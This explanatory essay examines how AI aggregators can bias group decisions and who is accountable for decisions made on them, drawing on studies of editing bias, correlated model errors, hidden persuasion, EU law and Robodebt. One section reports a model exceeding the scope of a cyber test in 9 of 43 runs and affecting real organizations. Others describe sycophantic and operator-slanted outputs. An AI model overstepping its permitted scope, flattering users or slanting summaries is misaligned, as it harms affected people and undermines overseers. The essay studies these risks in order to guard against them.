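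Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), before and after editing. The researchers left out edits that switched sides, since a writer would probably reject those. The remaining edits still shifted the texts in a consistent direction. In one of the two datasets, for example, Gemma 3 12B made posts more favorable on five topics and less favorable on the sixth, atheism. The other models showed similar patterns, except on a few topics where the shift could have been due to chance.

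Those five topics include both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A political leaning can't easily explain a shift toward both, so the models may partly have been making the posts' tone more positive, which the classifiers labeled as support. That would still be a problem for the city, because if its tool slightly softens every objection to closing the center, the council will think the dispute is milder than it is.

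A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of how it will edit. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and the models expressed favorable opinions of atheism but made other people's posts less favorable to it. The city should therefore test the tool on real comments by asking people on each side whether the edited versions are as strong as the originals.

### How a small bias grows when people read one another

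An edit to one comment may be too slight to notice. To study what happens when people keep reading and responding to edited comments, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of social influence. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion, which has weight λ (their "stubbornness"), and what the people around them appear to think, which has weight 1 − λ.

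In the extended version, an AI edits each opinion before anyone else sees it:

perceived opinion = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here m is the weight the original opinion keeps, and ν is the AI's neutral point. The AI leaves an opinion at ν unchanged and pulls every other opinion toward it.

Suppose residents' average opinion on closing the city center is 0.50, the AI's neutral point is 0.70, m is 0.9 and everyone's stubbornness is 0.2. One round of editing makes the average opinion look like 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.52. After reading the edited comments, residents move to 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. Their next comments reflect this new average, and the AI edits those too. The average reaches 0.528 after the second round and 0.536 after the third, and eventually settles at about 0.557.

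The AI's edits moved opinions by only 0.02 at the start, but the final shift is 0.057. If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the original shift grows by a factor of

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

which is 0.8/0.28, or 2.86, in this example. More stubborn groups are safer. With m at 0.9, the bias grows only if people give their original opinions less than about 47% of the weight. If residents gave them 60%, the final shift would be about 0.013, smaller than the effect of a single edit.

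The researchers also simulated this process on a map of about 80,000 Twitter users, using edits modeled on Gemma's. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favored the smaller side. But these are simulations, and real people might notice that a tool keeps changing their meaning and stop using it.

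The risk depends on whether group members read one another's edited comments. In a written consultation where only officials read the responses, the shift would stay at 0.02. A deliberation that runs for several rounds is at greater risk. In this model, letting members read one another's original words eliminates the effect.

### How one instruction slanted Grok's explanations

Bias can also come from the instructions a company gives its model. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the AI model Grok adds context to a user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Grok the instructions that X had published and had it explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, five times each. Every explanation contained three claims, and another model classified all 1,170 claims by which side they supported.

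Grok was more supportive of pro-life posts than pro-choice ones. The share of claims that supported the post was 35% for pro-choice posts and more than half for pro-life posts, an estimated difference of 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38).

They then removed X's four guidelines for Grok one at a time. The guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it there was no significant bias in either direction.

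X wrote that guideline for posts on any subject, and someone reading it might not guess that it would affect explanations of abortion posts. Outsiders could trace this bias only because X had made the instructions public. A group that buys an aggregator should therefore ask for its instructions and for permission to rerun it with each instruction removed in turn.

### Why a panel of models is less independent than it looks

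Consulting several models helps protect a group from one model's bias only if the models make different mistakes. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no connection between the two is publicly known. Two vendors' products may therefore be much more similar than they appear.

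Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what shared errors cost a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between their errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The panel of nine models, with a correlation of 0.39, was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

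*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar with a panel of 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In both studies, the panel did little or no better than its best member:

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first dataset | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
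| Relation between two sentences, second dataset | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better of two hypotheses | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panels, because a group doesn't know beforehand which model will be best. But luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 6 points, and a group with past cases can check which of its models has been most accurate. On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

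Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, that answer was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the more than 99.9% expected from nine independent judges of similar accuracy. The correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Giving the more accurate models more weight didn't solve the problem, and the best method Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

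The same pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By Kohli's formula, three such models count as 1.2 independent votes, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since two people who both say 60% will both be 40 points off if the event happens.

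Panels can still be useful. On Metaculus, teams of two to ten bots did better than the best bot alone. But the study of pooled diagnoses found that a hospital with one model will often learn more from a doctor's independent opinion than from a second model.

Shared errors can also extend beyond a single group. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of the same applicants for interview. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with fewer than 1% if the models' choices had been unrelated. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared errors don't explain the whole excess. Still, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital gains less than she expects if both hospitals defer to AI, even when they use different models.

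### Finding shared errors without an answer key

A group might try to reduce shared errors by choosing models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this helps less than one would hope. They studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the answer is

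p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. That share would rise to 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family. With a correlation of 0.26, their average for models from different families, it would be 8.2%. Choosing more accurate models would help much more than choosing models from different families. If each model accepted only 10% of false claims, 4.2% would get past both, even with a correlation of 0.36.

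The measured benefit of mixing model families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claims slightly less often than pairs from the same family under one method (8.9% against 9.8%), and slightly more often under the other (8.9% against 8.4%). A group should therefore prioritize accuracy over variety when choosing models.

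Their paper also offers a check for when nobody knows the right answer. The group asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "most residents who mentioned deliveries opposed the closure" and "most residents who mentioned deliveries did not oppose the closure". Exactly one claim is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

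This check misses shared errors when models consistently accept a false claim and reject its true opposite. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those pairs, the check catches 6 shared errors and misses the other 4. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in written answers. The check can show that a panel is unreliable, but a panel that passes may still share errors that the check missed.

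Having one model grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A ministry that uses a second model to check its summaries should first test that model on summaries that people have already checked.

### Seeking approval instead of accuracy

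An aggregator can also fail because it is optimized for something other than accuracy. Developers often train models on people's ratings, and the Habermas Machine chooses statements by how highly it predicts members will rank them. Ratings lead to accurate statements only if the raters can tell what is accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people often can't tell when they are being given false claims. Across its experiments, nearly 7,000 people chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive each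 type of persuader was better than the number of accurate claims did.

A system trained on such ratings could learn to write confidently detailed statements whether or not the details are right. The experiments show that readers wouldn't reliably rate such statements lower, but they don't show that any aggregator now in use has learned to write them. To guard against this, a group can ask members whether they endorse a statement, have someone else compare it with the original responses, and treat high endorsement with a poor match as a warning.

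### Flattering whoever asks

Suppose two officials give an AI the same 1,000 responses. One asks it why residents want the center closed to cars, and the other asks why they don't. Each could receive a summary that supports what they already thought.

Direct tests of this in aggregators are hard to find, but researchers have shown something similar in related uses. When Grok's explanations of posts favored a side, it was usually the post's side. Its claims supported pro-choice posts 35% of the time and opposed them 10% of the time, and they opposed pro-life posts only 4% of the time. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because the background to an argument often includes the facts that support it. In the trial of AI as a second opinion, the model's supposedly independent analysis was far more likely to include a physician's three diagnoses if the model had received them first.

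A group can avoid much of the problem by agreeing on one neutral request that leaves out who is asking and what they hope to hear. It can also test the aggregator by having members on opposite sides each write a request for a summary of the same material. The summaries may differ in emphasis, but they should report the same numbers and main arguments.

### Serving the company that runs the system

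The company that runs an aggregator can give it instructions that the group never sees. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses this case to introduce the danger. People noticed it quickly, but a subtler slant would be harder to spot and is easy to produce. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a political viewpoint to the models' instructions, the bias in the models' edits shifted to match, and a sufficiently conservative viewpoint could reverse their usual bias in favor of abortion.

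How far such a slant would change people's minds is less certain. Two large studies from 2026 suggest very different levels of risk. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI moved people's agreement with policy proposals by about 13 points out of 100, in chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them for hours, moved it by about 8. In another experiment, where each participant could donate part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

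The AI seems to have won simply by producing more text. Its messages averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Most of the effect also faded, with only 1.9 points of the shift remaining when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later.

Velez and colleagues tested a hidden slant in a general-purpose chatbot they built, which 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks. For some users, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. A broader three-question measure showed a small but statistically significant shift (0.034 standard deviations). A single openly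 persuasive conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points and the broader measure by 0.36 standard deviations.

The hidden slant failed partly because people seldom encountered it. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned. But even those who saw the arguments changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. Passing mentions contained a median of 54 words about the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

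An aggregator falls somewhere between these two cases. The group consults it on the question to be decided, so the subject always comes up, but it doesn't usually argue with each member for 14 minutes. The closest evidence is a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to present social media more positively to half of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as far as in the eight-week test and half as far as in the open conversation. Three weeks later, 0.10 remained. The topic was different, so these comparisons are only approximate, but a group should expect a slanted explanation to have a real effect on its members.

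Neither study measured what happens when people defer. If a council adopts an aggregator's summary as its account of what residents want, a slant in the summary affects the decision even if it changes nobody's views. The small effect in the eight-week test is therefore little reassurance for a group that defers.

The group also can't rely on its members to notice a slant. People who had used the slanted chatbot were more inclined to say it was trying to persuade them, but only by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. A difference that small shows up in a survey of 2,000 people but would not be noticeable in a committee of ten. Velez and colleagues suggest auditing a chatbot by repeatedly sending it the same prompts and looking for changes in its answers. A ministry could do this by keeping the inputs from 20 past consultations and rerunning them whenever the vendor updates the system.

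Participants may try to game the inputs as well, for instance by planting material where the model will find it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can be wrong because people acted on it. If a model predicts that a hospital will run out of beds, and the hospital opens another ward in response, the shortage never comes. The forecast will get a bad score even though it was useful.

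The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, and a published forecast frightens depositors, so that every 10 points in the forecast add 8 points to the real chance of failure. The next table shows how three forecasts would score on average.

| Published chance of failure | Real chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
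| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast remains correct once people have read it, but it scores worst of the three. The other two score equally well, although one almost certainly destroys the bank. The Brier score rewards forecasters for making events predictable, regardless of what happens to the depositors.

In theory, a model trained on forecasts that influence events could learn to make outcomes more certain. There seems to be no documented case of an AI forecaster doing this. Training on questions that have already resolved doesn't create this incentive, because the model's forecasts can't change the answers.

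When a forecast could affect the outcome, a group can keep the forecast private until it has decided. It can also ask for a separate forecast for each action it might take, such as the chance of a bed shortage with and without an extra ward. When it compares the AI's record with its own, it should leave out questions where the forecast could have affected the outcome.

### Goals that the developer did not intend

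A model may also learn goals that nobody meant it to have, which AI researchers call misalignment. Researchers have seen models act in ways that no one approved. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of a model called Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

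An aggregator that only reads responses and writes a summary has far fewer ways to cause harm. There seems to be no documented case of one distorting a group's answer to serve its own goal. But this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a small distortion in a summary would be much harder to notice than an attack on someone's computer.

Developers can't yet rule the problem out either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behavior. It also says this could be wrong, because models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and some kinds of misalignment may appear only in particular situations.

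METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They put less faith in the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards, and they judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and they relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could also have blocked publication, although it removed nothing.

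The review covers catastrophes, not how likely a model is to slant a consultation summary. But if a leading developer can't confidently rule out severe misalignment, a city can't assume that its vendor has ruled out the milder kinds. Good results on test cases are only partly reassuring, because a model might behave differently on a real, contentious question. Limiting what the aggregator can do is safer. The city can give it only the responses, with no internet access and no ability to send messages or change files, and can keep the originals where the model can't alter them.

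### Checking the aggregator

When the inputs are numbers or votes, a group can start by comparing the aggregate with a plain average or majority vote of the same inputs. Suppose an aggregator's estimates average 3 beds above the plain average across 16 questions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 beds. The average difference is then uncertain by about 4/√16, or 1 bed, so a gap of 3 is unlikely to be chance. This shows that the aggregator tends to estimate higher than the plain average, but not that it is wrong, because the members may all have been guessing too low. Only the outcomes can show which is more accurate, so the group should score both once it knows them.

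When the AI produces a written statement, the group can compare it with votes that members cast before the AI read their comments. If 60% voted to close the center and the statement describes "broad support" for closing it, someone should ask why.

Rerunning the system with the inputs shuffled can show whether the output depends on their order, but it can't reveal a steady bias, which appears in every run. The group needs a second aggregator to detect that bias, preferably one that works differently. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested came from five families and mostly slanted texts in the same direction, so a second language model might repeat the first one's bias. A vote count, or the judgment of a person who has read 50 of the original responses, is a better comparison.

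| Failure | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Steady bias in numbers | The aggregate is usually above, or usually below, the members' average | Compare it with a plain average, then score both against outcomes |
| Edits that shift opinions | Edited comments are milder or stronger than the originals | Ask people on each side to compare a sample; let members read the originals |
| Dependence on input order | The summary changes from one run to the next | Rerun with the inputs shuffled |
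| Shared errors in a panel of models | The models rarely disagree, even on hard cases | Count how often they are wrong together; ask about claims and their opposites |
| Seeking approval | Members endorse a text that leaves out the main dispute | Have someone else compare it with the original responses |
| Flattery | The answer changes with who asks or how they ask | Have members on opposite sides request the same summary |
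| Serving the operator | Answers on one subject change after an update | Rerun old cases; test each instruction by removing it; use a second aggregator |
| Forecasts that alter outcomes | People act on the forecast before the outcome is known | Keep it private, or ask for a forecast for each possible action |
| Unintended goals | Unexplained omissions or actions, or no sign at all | Restrict what the system can do; compare its answer with a plain vote |

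## Who answers for a decision made on the aggregate

Suppose a hospital's confirmation tree sends a patient home with a melanoma. Her dermatologist suspected cancer, the AI classified the mole as harmless, and a colleague broke the tie in the AI's favor. When the patient asks who is accountable, she could mean who can give her the reasons, who could have changed the outcome, who is legally liable, or who will put it right. If one dermatologist had decided alone, that dermatologist or her employer would answer for nearly all of this. Sharing the decision weakens each kind of accountability in a different way.

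It is hard to give reasons for the decision because each vote may rest on a different one. The colleague might have thought the mole was a wart, while the AI might have classified it as a blood vessel growth. Both count as "harmless", so that answer wins two to one, although no diagnosis got more than one vote. The hospital can explain its voting rule to the patient, but the rule doesn't explain why anyone thought her mole was harmless.

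The power to change the outcome is spread across several people too. The patient's dermatologist lost it once the rule overrode her judgment. The colleague had it for a few minutes, perhaps without knowing that anyone suspected cancer. The manager who adopted the tree could have chosen another rule but never saw the patient.

Each of them can also deflect legal liability. The colleague can point to the AI's agreement, the developer to the doctors who were supposed to check its output, and the hospital to the studies that favor the tree.

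Redress depends on somebody finding the mistake and having the power to correct it. If the patient asks the hospital to look again and it runs the same photograph through the same AI, the hospital will probably miss the mistake again.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but the main ones don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

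| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk AI, and the duties of organizations that use it | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure of some AI-written text | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the AI's role in a decision | Doubtful before 2 December 2027 |
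| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing | Since May 2018 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Harm from defective products, including software | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), the rules will apply to medical devices from August 2028. A diagnostic system already on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

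Once the rules apply, developers will have to build systems that people can oversee. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organization using the system, such as the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the "competence, training and authority" to do it, support them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

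A forecasting team's pooled probability or a city's consultation summary will usually fall outside these rules, because neither is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 50 is more relevant to the city. A body that publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must say that an AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

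The status of the right to an explanation is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when an official makes the final decision. The July amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The article also covers only the listed uses, not AI in regulated products, so it would seldom help someone whose hospital used diagnostic software. The European consumer organization BEUC (2026) argues that people can't challenge a decision if they can't find out why it was made.

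### When the score is the decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorizes. When an organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The conditions for using these exceptions are stricter for health data.

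A ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), makes it risky for an organization to try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described the method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the decisions.

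The German court that referred the case saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, no one would have to explain the score to the applicant. SCHUFA wouldn't have to because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision if it "plays a determining role" in granting credit. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

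Suppose a benefits office pools three models' estimates of how likely a claim is to be fraudulent and rejects nearly every claim that scores above 80%. Under the court's reasoning, the pooled score may already be the decision, even if a person signs the rejection letter. If the pool also includes two caseworkers' independent judgments, the score no longer comes solely from automated processing, and the ruling doesn't settle that case.

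European data protection authorities judge the signature by a similar test. Their guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count. In 2025 the CJEU ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a system used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone isn't enough.

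Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025. However, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the idea. The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A few days later, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the European Parliament had no position yet. The existing wording applies until the governments and Parliament reach a deal.

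### Who pays for a wrong diagnosis

In the United States, an injured patient usually sues for negligence under state law. She has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and that this caused the harm. A doctor who makes a careless diagnosis can be negligent even if the AI agreed with it, and a doctor who overrides a correct AI isn't automatically negligent. The hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and may also be liable for choosing or running a system carelessly. The patient can also sue the developer, although courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

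The dermatologist whom the confirmation tree overruled had recorded the right answer, which helps her. But if she is still the patient's treating doctor, a court could ask why she let a woman she suspected of having cancer go home. A hospital that lets a rule overrule its doctors should therefore give them a quick way to object.

European countries have their own malpractice laws, and most also require the patient to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, which makes developers liable for defective software without proof of negligence but doesn't make hospitals liable for using the software badly. Under this directive, courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

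Sweden's patient insurance compensates people for avoidable injuries without requiring them to prove which doctor was negligent. This suits shared decisions because the patient doesn't have to work out whether the doctors, the AI or the rule was at fault. But compensation without blame does less to discourage future mistakes, unless the hospital investigates anyway.

### Following a wrong answer or overriding a right one

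A clinician who sees the aggregate can go wrong by following it or by overriding it. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that jurors blame a clinician more for overriding a correct AI than for missing something the AI also missed.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,300 US adults short accounts of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was being sued. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports these shares of participants who held the radiologist liable:

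| | AI also missed it | AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without using AI.

This could distort a doctor's judgment. She might have to choose between two treatments, where either mistake would do equal harm. If jurors would blame her 73% of the time for wrongly overriding the AI and 50% of the time for wrongly following it, she would minimize her chance of being blamed by overriding it only when she is more than 59% sure that she is right (0.73/1.23). The patient would be better off if she overrode it whenever she was more than 50% sure.

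However, the experiment may understate the risk of following a wrong answer. When the AI missed the bleed, the radiologist had missed it too. Jurors might be much harsher on a doctor who spotted the bleed and then deferred to the AI.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing this. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked roughly 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. Accepting advice to give the standard dose reduced the blame. But when the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard dose did not similarly reduce the blame. This result ran against a 2019 argument by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen that the safest course under existing law was to stick to standard care whatever the AI advised.

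On this evidence, a clinician probably risks more by overriding a correct aggregate, at least when it recommends ordinary care. The same studies suggest that disclosing the AI's error rate can reduce that risk. When participants in the brain bleed case learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for overriding it fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital should therefore record the system's error rate at the time of the decision.

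People also seem less likely to blame a radiologist who first reads the scan without the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the radiologist missed the bleed under both workflows tested. When she looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty. When she read it once without the AI and again with it, 53% did. The extra reading takes time, but a radiologist who fears lawsuits may otherwise order more tests to protect herself, and one of the researchers notes in Penn State's account that patients bear the anxiety and expense of those tests.

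People reading a summary are a poor substitute for a jury that has heard experts from both sides, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. These results are better evidence of the judgment doctors might fear than of how often they would lose in court.

### What happened in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how all four kinds of accountability can fail together. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments.

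The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, it sent the person a request to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The agency would then demand money she didn't owe.

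Before the scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by contacting employers. At its peak, the automated system started about 20,000 cases a week and left people to prove that they owed nothing.

Many people could have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that using averaged income to calculate welfare debts was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. Frontline staff saw that debts were wrong and told their managers. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal those rulings, which would have led to public decisions, or apply them to other cases, so thousands of other people kept receiving the same kind of demand.

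The government conceded a test case in November 2019 and stopped relying on averaging alone. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government repaid the money it had collected, agreed to A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The royal commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It found that senior officials had misled the ombudsman who examined the scheme, and that ministers had failed to ask obvious questions. The report recommended that the government explain in plain language when it automates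 decisions, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and let independent experts inspect the rules. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay all their childcare benefits. It had used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

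Neither case involved a language model, and neither system pooled independent judgments. Robodebt's central error was a division by 26 that anyone could have checked by hand. A language model's errors may differ from case to case, so they could be harder to find.

Robodebt applied a wrong rule with correct arithmetic, so an official who checked the sums in every case would have found no errors. Someone therefore has to answer for the rule itself. A public body also shouldn't treat silence as agreement with the aggregate, since many people don't understand the letter or never receive it. When an appeal exposes an error in the method, the body should reopen every case decided by that method, including those that were never appealed.

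### Whether human sign-off keeps anyone answerable

Many organizations respond to such failures by requiring a person to approve each decision. Defenders of this requirement argue that a named person has a reason to look carefully, can hear facts the system never received, and gives the public someone to question. Robodebt partly supports their argument, because it removed the officials who used to call employers.

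The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks the named person often ends up protecting the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which gives way in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when its sensors iced up, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions, and much of the public blame fell on them.

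Ben Green objects that sign-off can justify systems nobody should use. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. An agency can then defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to a reviewer who was never likely to catch its mistakes. Green would make agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that their form of oversight works, and then submit that case to public review.

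The evidence favors the critics on ordinary sign-off, in which a reviewer sees the AI's answer and approves it. The experiments on automation bias found that reviewers miss many AI errors. The mock jurors also behaved much as Elish would predict, since half held the radiologist liable for a brain bleed that the AI had also missed.

But operators aren't always powerless. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. Federal investigators faulted both, Uber for inadequate safety procedures and the driver for looking at her phone. She could have been watching the road, so she was more than a crumple zone.

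Sign-off also works better when the reviewer contributes an independent judgment, as the tie-breakers in the confirmation tree do. In the follow-up study, mock jurors blamed the radiologist less when she had first read the scan on her own, which suggests that people recognize the difference an independent judgment makes.

Before an organization asks someone to sign off on decisions, it can calculate how many she has time to check. A caseworker who approves 240 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If a real check takes 20 minutes, she can do only 24, so signing all 240 would put her name on 216 decisions she had no time to review. The agency could instead have her check 24 cases properly and answer for those, and name the manager who decided to leave the other 216 to the system as the person who answers for them.

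The same division of responsibility suits the hospital. Doctors should answer for their own judgments and for any override they make or decline to make. A named director should answer for adopting the tree, choosing the AI's threshold and deciding who breaks ties. If no director will accept responsibility for the rule, the hospital shouldn't ask its doctors to answer for the results.

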